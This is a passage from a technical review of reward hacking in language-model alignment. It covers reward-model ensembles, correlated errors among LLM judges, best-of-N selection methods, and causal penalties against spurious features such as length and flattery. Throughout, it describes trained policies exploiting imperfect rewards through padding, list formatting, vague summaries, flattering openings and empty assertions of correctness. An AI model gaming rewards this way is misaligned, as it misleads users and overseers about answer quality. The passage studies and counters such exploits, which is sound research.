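| Fine-tuning ensemble, 220 million | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
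| Pretraining ensemble, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Single, 770 million | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretraining ensemble, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

At 220 million parameters, the strongest optimisation lowered the score for the single model, the fine-tuning ensemble and the pretraining ensemble. At 770 million, it lowered the score for all but the pretraining ensemble, whose score kept rising, and at 3 billion it lowered none of the three.

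These scores probably overstate the policies' quality. The PaLM 2 judge detected more reward hacking than the larger T5 model did. The T5 model had learned from the same preferences as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues were more negative about ensembles than Coste and colleagues. One likely reason is that Eisenstein's group trained on human preferences, which can contain systematic biases as well as random noise.

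### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how responses changed during reinforcement learning with pretraining ensembles of 770-million-parameter models, and found several exploits that the ensembles did not prevent.

- In assistant dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
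- News summaries trained for consistency became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains little that could contradict the article.

The Reddit data contained a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, and training greatly exaggerated both. The lists are harder to explain because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Checking the preference data for a bias towards lists would not have revealed one.

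Ensembles of either kind helped little on the news task. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that brevity was such a simple way to earn a high score that every reward model favoured it.

#### Agreement far from the training data

Training forces reward models to agree on responses like those in the data, but leaves their scores for very different responses largely undetermined. Models with similar architectures and the same data tend to extend the same trends in the same direction, so their scores for these responses may not vary enough for a pessimistic rule to penalize them. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. They expect the same weakness in other methods that ignore distance from the data, such as scoring a response repeatedly with parts of the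 network switched off.

For example, suppose that summaries in the training data have around 30 words, and that five reward models learn to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points for each extra word. These differences hardly affect scores on the training data. A summary padded to 130 words gains between 8 and 12 points, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Taking the minimum score still adds 8 points for the padding, and taking the mean minus one standard deviation adds 8.6. The models' scores differ more for the longer summary, but all five score it higher than the short one.

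A variance penalty grows with the square of the extra length, so it eventually outweighs the bonus. With a weight of 0.1, which Coste and colleagues used in one experiment, the combined score would keep rising until the summary was 2,500 words too long.

### How often language models err together

Developers increasingly use prompted language models as judges, and judges from different companies should in principle be more varied than five models trained with the same recipe. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected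 because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but this agreement still leads a group of judges to make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. After accounting for both factors, they found that more accurate models also shared more errors. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

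Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the correlation formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

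Some of these sentences are ambiguous, which could make the judges look more alike than they are. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the sentences where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. The correlation was 0.44 on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, where the task is much closer to what reward models do. The panel chose the right response in 92.7% of these pairs, while the best single judge did so in 95.5%.

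Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found a similar problem with filters that accept consistent verdicts, as 60% of 2,014 errors were in verdicts that passed a standard consistency threshold. Consistency was still informative, because the odds of error were about eight times as high for inconsistent verdicts.

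The average correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent, so the average correlation is zero. If the third judge is wrong exactly when only one of the other two is wrong, all three are never wrong together. If the third is instead wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together 25% of the time.

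Shared mistakes matter most for the minimum rule, which needs only one member to give a bad response a low score. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) counted how often all the models it tested failed on the same problem. On the MATH-500 test, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models. On the 130 graduate-level science questions that 52 models all answered, at least one model was always correct. Those questions are multiple-choice, so with 52 models some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

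### Whether more varied members help

Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles are good evidence that variety helps, because the members differed only in their seeds and were about equally accurate. Mixing model families has had less consistent results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of judge model and prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The whole panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge.

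Kohli found that a judge's family made much less difference. The correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most similar pairs were all judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's worth from 2.2 votes to 1.9, because the strongest judges tended to fail on the same items.

A more varied panel can also include less accurate members. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

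p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two reward models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong on the same input from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less correlated partner has an error rate of 25%, the chance is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rise came from two families each represented by one rather inaccurate model, and it disappeared when they left those families out. The rate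 for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of particular models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

Afrin and Shihab found that combining judges modestly improved best-of-N selection. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems, and about 3% of its answers were correct. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges. The five-judge score also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than single judges' scores did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

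### Training against a group of judges

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether a group of judges could withstand prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, without using the correct answers in the reward. Instead, a judge was asked whether each solution's answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". With the model acting as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued well beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic assertions that the answer must be right, often repeating the answer many times.

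Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The policy had again learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges rewarded.

Averaging logarithms is fairly pessimistic. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, averaging the logarithms yields a probability of only 31%, compared with about 75% for the ordinary average. A single very low score would therefore have reduced the reward considerably. The collapse suggests that the policy found responses that few of the judges scored very low, even though the four came from different developers. All four were small models, and one was the model being trained, so a stronger group might have delayed the collapse.

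Giving a single judge the correct answers to a small fraction of the training problems worked better than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

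## Choosing among many samples without rewarding exploits

Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model, so a remedy for reward hacking can only change which candidate is returned. A developer can draw fewer candidates, choose among them less greedily, or lower the scores of candidates that look unusual. These changes need little or no training and are easy to reverse, but they do not correct the reward model's errors.

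### The winner's curse

The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value and pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in best-of-N, where the response with the highest proxy reward is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Suppose N responses are equally good and the reward errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is then too high by 1.77 points on average for N = 16, and by 3.24 for N = 1,000.

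Like the independent errors discussed earlier, this doesn't by itself lower the gold reward. The gold reward falls only if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those ranked slightly below them.

To study when this happens, Khalaf and colleagues replace each proxy reward with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nothing is lost, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. All N candidates fall below percentile u with probability uᴺ, so the winner's percentile has density N uᴺ⁻¹. If g(u) is the average gold reward of responses at percentile u, the expected gold reward of best-of-N is

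∫ g(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

In one of their examples, g(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. The gold reward therefore peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. Its expected value is 0.19 for a single response, 0.68 for N = 12 or 13, 0.32 for N = 80 and 0.03 for N = 1,000.

Their main theorem is that the expected gold reward changes direction at most once as N grows. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

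The theorem as printed is too general because it covers any bounded gold reward. A counterexample adds excellent answers to the earlier example of ordinary answers, good answers and exploits. These excellent answers have a reference probability of one in a million, a gold reward of 5 and a proxy reward of 8. The expected gold reward then peaks at about 1.78 for N = 36, falls to −2.9 at N = 10,000, and climbs back to about 2.1 at N = 1,000,000, so it has two turning points. The result does hold if g(u) turns at most once, for instance if quality rises with the proxy reward up to some percentile and then declines. Under that condition, a developer who finds a peak knows that no larger N does better.

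### Finding the turning point

HedgeTune, the tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the N at which gold reward stops rising. A small increase in N changes the density by an amount proportional to (1 + N ln u) uᴺ⁻¹. This is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it, so a larger N moves probability from the lower responses to the top ones. At the turning point the gold reward gained above that percentile equals the gold reward lost below it:

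∫ g(u) · (1 + N ln u) uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0.

HedgeTune estimates g(u) from a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a gold score, then solves the equation numerically. It doesn't need the language model's probabilities. The gold scores might come from a stronger judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Khalaf and colleagues present this as a calibration that a developer does once.

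The sample has to be large enough to contain the exploits. If exploits make up one response in 1,000, a sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing none. In that case, the gold reward would appear to rise all the way to the top percentile, and HedgeTune would return a very large N. The calibration also gives one N for all prompts like those in the sample, although some prompts may have many more exploits than others.

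#### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and returns candidate i with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/λ), where uᵢ is the candidate's score and λ has the same role as the weight of a KL penalty. A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large λ picks a candidate almost uniformly at random.

This separates the strength of optimisation from the number of candidates. In the original three-answer example, ordinary best-of-1,000 has an expected gold reward of −1.16. Soft best-of-1,000 with λ = 1/36 reaches about 1.77, close to the 1.78 of ordinary best-of-36, and drawing more candidates hardly changes the result. This result depends on converting the scores to percentiles. With raw scores and a very large N, soft best-of-N approaches the exponential tilt, whose gold reward never exceeded 0.44 in this example. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*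 (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses the soft version to analyse ordinary best-of-N and derives bounds on its KL divergence from the reference policy.

Best-of-Poisson draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The returned response falls below percentile u with probability u · exp(−μ(1 − u)), which is almost the same distribution as an exponential tilt of the percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues found that, at equal average proxy reward, the two distributions' KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007. A developer can therefore imitate a policy trained under a KL penalty on percentile scores without training one, and can change the penalty by changing μ.

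Best-of-Poisson does not protect against exploits any better than ordinary best-of-N. With μ = 35, which means 36 candidates on average, its expected gold reward in the three-answer example is 1.77, and this falls as μ grows.

#### The experiments

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They made the proxy reward agree with the gold reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. HedgeTune located the peaks in gold reward for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. When they reversed the relationship for only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with the best λ earned about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

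For a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues reused Coste and colleagues' set-up, with 12,600 responses per prompt and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models. Reward hacking was more pronounced when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and when the proxy had less training data. In those runs, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak of ordinary best-of-N and then stayed nearly flat. The researchers chose the settings with an ordinary parameter search, so the runs show that good settings exist but do not test HedgeTune itself.

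Some of the other runs show that relying on a single calibration is risky. With some proxies, the gold reward fell as soon as N increased, so a random response was the best choice. With others, it fell or stayed level at small and medium N and then rose, a pattern Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. In the second case, someone who had tested only small N would have stopped too early.

In the realistic runs, careful tuning matched the peak of best-of-N but didn't exceed it. Doing better requires information beyond the ranking of samples by proxy score.

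### Limiting how far the selected answers can drift

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how good any method could be if it may only draw responses from the reference policy, look up their probabilities and score them with an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on two quantities. One is the mean squared reward error on the reference policy's responses, ε². The other is coverage, which describes how often the reference policy already gives the answers one would like to see. For a desirable policy π*, they define it as

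C = the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over responses y drawn from π*.

In the three-answer example, a policy that gives only good answers has C = 1/0.099 ≈ 10.1, where a smaller C means better coverage. The exploits are the only source of error, so ε² = 0.001 × 9² = 0.081.

Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every method falls short of π* by at least an amount proportional to √(Cε²). Best-of-N can fall short by more than this. One part of its shortfall shrinks roughly as C/N, because more candidates make a good one more likely to appear, and another part grows as √(Nε²).

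The growing part is an upper limit on the winner's average reward error. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. In the example with N = 1,000, the limit is 9 points and the actual average error is 5.7.

Even when N is chosen to balance the two parts, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Making ε eight times smaller divides the bound by four, whereas the best possible method would divide it by eight. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to a tradeoff in choosing N, since drawing more samples turns up better answers but also weakens the only restraint on exploits.

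#### Accepting answers at random

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting for each job. It aims at the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty with weight β:

π(y) = π₀(y) · max{0, (r(y) − c)/β}.

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The method draws N candidates and finds the c for which the last factor averages 1 across them. It then goes through the candidates one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to that factor, and returns the first one accepted. These acceptance probabilities are scaled so that a response with the highest possible score is always accepted.

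In the three-answer example, setting β = 0.204 gives c = 0. This is the threshold used earlier to illustrate a chi-squared penalty, so the expected gold reward is again 1.85, slightly above the best that ordinary best-of-N can reach. The method accepts a good answer a third of the time and an exploit every time, but it rarely returns an exploit because it stops after about 29 candidates on average, usually before drawing one. Raising the limit from a few hundred candidates to a million would barely change the result.

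The formal guarantee says that the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β,

provided N is large enough for the chosen β. The second term is the cost of staying too close to the reference policy, and the third is the cost of trusting a faulty reward model. Setting β = √(ε²/C) makes all three terms equal and matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. In the example this β is about 0.09, and the expected gold reward is 1.73. A developer rarely knows C or ε², so in practice β also needs tuning against gold scores. Once β is fixed, however, extra candidates cannot push performance below the guarantee.

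#### Too much caution with good reward models

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-N on mathematics and science questions, using 8,192 candidates. The table gives the relative change in Mistral-7B's accuracy compared with a single response.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
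| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model, but with ArmoRM it lost a good part of the improvement on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues used the best β in each case but kept N at 8,192, so the comparison already favoured their method.

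They offer a theoretical reason for the small differences elsewhere. On these tasks an answer is either right or wrong, and the ideal policy gives only right answers, raising the probability of each by the same factor. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then close to optimal.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the method is too conservative because a limit on the whole distribution treats all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones. The ArmoRM results are consistent with this criticism.

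Block, who also worked on Huang and colleagues' study, raised a different objection with Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). Because preference data contain only comparisons, the paper measures success by win rate and reward-model quality by the share of pairs that the proxy orders wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. That method depends on the spacing of the scores, which a reward model can get wrong even when it orders every pair correctly.

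However, a win rate does not measure how bad a losing answer is. In the three-answer example, the proxy misorders only 0.2% of pairs, and an exploit counts as one lost comparison whether its gold reward is −3 or −3,000. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that misordering few pairs does not guarantee a high average gold reward. For a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous advice, that average may matter more than the win rate.

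Best-of-N still degrades under their measure when N is too large, so Sriraman and Block add a penalty of their own. It applies only to the part of a response's probability that exceeds M times its probability under the reference policy. If the penalty is strong enough to act as a strict cap, the policy with the highest proxy reward is the reference policy restricted to the top 1/M of its responses, ranked by proxy reward. With M = 10, the three-answer example gives 99% good answers, 1% exploits and an expected gold reward of 1.95, however many candidates are available. With M = 1,000 it gives only exploits, so this method also depends on choosing M well.

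### Penalising unfamiliar answers one at a time

Penalizing responses individually can help distinguish between two candidates with equally high scores. Ensembles can base the penalty on how much their reward models disagree, but this requires several models, and they tend to make the same mistakes far from their training data.

Regularised best-of-N, introduced in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai et al., 2024), compares the candidates with each other. It adds to each proxy reward a term that is higher for candidates resembling the rest of the sample, so an unusual response needs a higher proxy reward to be selected. The number of comparisons grows with the square of N, and 512 candidates form 130,816 pairs. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara et al., 2025) presents a randomised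 version with a guarantee against worst-case proxy rewards. It also tests a simpler rule based on sentence length, which outperformed the earlier methods in the paper's experiments.

#### Predicting the reward model's features

Yu and colleagues measure familiarity without comparing candidates. They adapt an idea from methods that encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to predict some features of the situations an agent has already visited. A large prediction error suggests that the situation is new, so those methods give the agent a bonus for it, which Yu and colleagues replace with a penalty.

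Their target is the reward model's hidden state after its tenth layer, T(x, y), a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. A separate, simpler network P learns to predict these numbers on answers that the language model wrote to training prompts. Nobody has to label those answers. For a new candidate the prediction error is

‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

Yu and colleagues put the errors and the proxy rewards on the same scale, subtract a multiple of the error from each candidate's reward, and return the candidate with the highest result. Each candidate needs one extra pass through the predictor, so the added computation grows in proportion to N.

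They tested the penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a small OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on the GSM8K training set, so they used MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, to test whether the penalty carries over to other problems. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates, with the highest accuracy at any N up to 512 in brackets.

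| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost 10 points. A developer who already knew the best N for the reward model alone would have gained about 3 points. The result wasn't very sensitive to the penalty's strength. On a scale from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone), weights of 0.6 and above all gave about 80% accuracy or more.

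In a separate comparison on GSM8K, the penalty was also more stable than the chi-squared method, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. Combining it with any of them gave about the same stability as the penalty alone.

The choice of features strongly affected accuracy. With a randomly initialised network as the target, the usual choice in exploration research, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. The two predictors with the lowest prediction error reached only 78.4% and 80.2%, while simpler ones reached between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very capable predictor also predicts the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

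#### A reward model that made selection worse

The bottom row of the table shows that adding the reward model to the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by less than 1 point. It lowered accuracy on the other two tests, halving it on BIG-Bench Hard.

On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as the number of candidates, N, grew. Picking at random would have kept accuracy level, so the reward model's top-ranked answers were wrong far more often than those it ranked lower. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to reward superficial signs of quality, such as detailed explanations, which led to wrong choices on problems much harder than those in its training data.

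The size of the improvement therefore depends on how poor the reward model was. Yu and colleagues report that their reward model did better on GSM8K than two newer ones of similar size, so it wasn't unusually weak for a small model. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, ArmoRM kept Mistral-7B's accuracy far above that of a single response even with 8,192 candidates. A penalty has much less to correct in that case, and the chi-squared method's GSM8K results show that a penalty can do harm.

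#### When unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Yu and colleagues' examples suggest that much of the benefit came from formatting. The prompts asked for the final number after a row of hash marks. In one case, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 candidates was a long, wrong answer without the marks, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore the format, and that the penalty filters those out.

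Following instructions is part of answering well, but a few lines of code could also reject answers that lack the hash marks. The baselines do not include such a check, so it is unclear how much the penalty adds beyond it.

Yu and colleagues also support the method with a proof for a simplified case. They represent each response as a list of normally distributed features and assume that quality depends only on features that vary in the predictor's training data. The reward model gives those features the correct weights and the others arbitrary weights. Best-of-N then achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible gold reward, about 71% if the irrelevant features contribute as much variance to the score as the relevant ones. With the penalty, the shortfall stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N. Since the best possible reward grows with N, the fraction achieved approaches 100% as N increases.

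The proof assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better. This is reasonable for grade-school arithmetic, where correct solutions look much alike, but doubtful for hard problems that the language model usually gets wrong, because the correct solution may be the unusual one. In the extended four-answer example, a penalty based on rarity that was strong enough to reject the exploits (one in 1,000) would also reject the excellent answers (one in a million). Selecting by the penalty alone can also give worse results as the number of samples, N, grows. On MATH-500, choosing the most familiar of 512 answers gave 11.9% accuracy, compared with 13.6% at the best smaller N.

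The opposite mistake occurs when a flaw is common. If the reference policy pads half of its answers, the predictor learns the features of padded answers too, and its prediction error is no larger for padded answers than for concise ones. The same applies to flattery and any other spurious feature that appears regularly in the policy's responses. Neither a smaller N nor a penalty on unfamiliar answers removes the extra points the reward model gives for such a feature.

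## Training reward models to ignore a named feature

Developers can train a reward model not to give extra points for a feature such as length or flattery. They first have to name the feature and measure it in every training response. They then have to separate the feature's own effect on the score from the effect of any real quality that comes with it, which is a causal question.

### How a biased label enters the score

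In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use one in *Beyond Reward Hacking* to show how a bias gets into a reward model. The spurious feature Z, such as length, affects the text of the response. The text determines the response's true quality g, and g affects the label, which records the judge's choice. Another arrow runs directly from Z to the label, because judges also favour length for its own sake.

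Suppose the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with g + bZ in place of g, so each unit of length is worth b points to them. The reward model then reaches its lowest possible loss by learning

r = g + bZ,

plus the usual constant C(x). It predicts the judges as well as anyone could, and its reward error is bZ. More comparisons from the same judges would only pin down b more precisely.

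### Invariance and independence

Researchers sometimes test a text classifier by changing something irrelevant, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and checking whether the prediction changes. Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of test into a definition. Write T(z) for the response as it would have been if the feature had had the value z. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

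r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′.

Checking directly that a reward model ignores a feature Z requires pairs of responses that differ only in Z. These pairs are easy to make when Z is a name or a pronoun, but much harder when Z is length, because a 100-word answer has no obvious 50-word version. Most methods therefore rely on a consequence of invariance that can be checked with ordinary preference data.

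Suppose a coin flip decides whether each response is long or short. An invariant reward model gives every response the score its short version would get. The coin flip doesn't affect the short version, so it doesn't affect the score. Long and short responses therefore have the same distribution of scores, so the score is statistically independent of Z.

In real data, a common cause may affect both length and the rest of the response. For example, a difficult prompt may lead to longer answers with more mistakes. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that an invariant model's score is then independent of Z only after conditioning on variables that account for these common causes.

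A reward model's score can be independent of a feature without being invariant to it. Suppose a reward model scores long answers 1 and short answers 0 on cooking questions, and does the opposite on programming questions. If both topics are equally common and half the answers to each are long, then half of the long answers and half of the short ones score 1. The score is therefore independent of length, but changing an answer's length would always change it. Fawkes and Evans use an abstract version of this example, and prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the feature would change a prediction.

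They also proved that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a prediction is invariant only if it uses nothing that Z affects. If length affects every part of a text, only constant scores are invariant. A useful reward model therefore may not be able to be exactly invariant to length.

### Separate heads for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, aimed for something weaker than independence, a score with no correlation with length. Their reward model has two output layers on one shared network. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The usual preference loss applies to the sum of the two, and training also minimises

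|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across all the responses in a training batch. The first term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0, and the second pushes the length score's correlation towards 1. A further term, the absolute value of the dot product of the two layers' weights, encourages them to use different directions in the network's features. After training, the developer throws the length head away and optimises against r_Q alone.

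Chen and colleagues trained the model on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of human conversations and rankings. Its rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01. Accuracy hardly changed overall, but it shifted between two kinds of pair:

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Preferred answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
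| Preferred answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN was still wrong on more than half of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary reward model chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, so both favoured length more than people did.

A score can favour longer answers like this and still have almost no correlation with length, because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 1 and 2, and answers of 300 and 400 words to another score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score is zero, although the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. Because the preference loss does not constrain C(x), training can reduce the correlation by lowering every score on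 prompts that attract long answers, which does not change the policy's incentive to write longer answers.

ODIN nevertheless produced better policies. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with those of the starting model, and plotted the results against average length so that a policy could not look better just by writing more. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained on an ordinary reward model, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic. They did so even though Chen and colleagues searched more settings for the ordinary reward model, including reward clipping and a length penalty. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's, by a margin that grew with length.

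### Penalising differences between groups

A score can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it, for instance by favouring answers of medium length. Wang and colleagues therefore sort the responses into M bins by the feature Z and measure how much the distribution of scores differs between each pair of bins. Their method works for any feature that a developer can divide into groups.

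Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a similarity function such as k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy between two groups is

average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity across the groups.

If two short answers score 0 and 1 and two long answers score 1 and 2, this gives 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 ≈ 0.43. If the long answers also scored 0 and 1, the result would be zero. With this similarity function, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

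The reward model then minimises

−E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))] + η Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, the sum runs over all pairs of bins, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues sometimes describe the penalty as acting on the reward model's internal representation, although their formula applies it to the score. Making the representation independent of Z is the stricter requirement, because the score is computed from it.

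The discrepancy is hard to estimate when there are many bins. In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues used 10 to 30 bins and a batch size of 128. If that means 128 preference pairs, 30 bins would hold an average of fewer than nine responses each. The bins also pool answers to different prompts, so shifts in C(x) can partly reduce this penalty as well.

#### Conditioning on the label

The penalty has two versions. The unconditional version compares all responses in one bin with all those in another. The conditional version compares preferred responses and rejected responses separately, so the score can still vary with length to the extent that preferred responses are longer.

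Veitch and colleagues showed that the right penalty depends on how the data were generated, and that the wrong one can backfire. If the label comes first and shapes the text, an invariant score is independent of Z among responses with the same label. If a judge reads the text and then chooses the label, as in Wang and colleagues' graph, that independence may not hold.

For example, suppose every pair contains a long answer and a short one, and each independently has a 50% chance of being good. The judge prefers the better answer but picks the long one when they are equally good. Preferred short answers are always good, while preferred long answers are good only two-thirds of the time. A perfect reward model would therefore give preferred short answers a higher average score, which the conditional penalty would discourage.

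### Four tests of the penalty

Wang and colleagues tested both versions with Llama-3 8B, training a policy with PPO against each reward model.

#### Planted flattery

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues added a spurious feature, the opening phrase "Yes, you are right.", to 1,727 question-and-answer examples. The phrase began the preferred response with a probability of 80% and the rejected response otherwise. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted how often the phrase appeared. The rate was 92.7% with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

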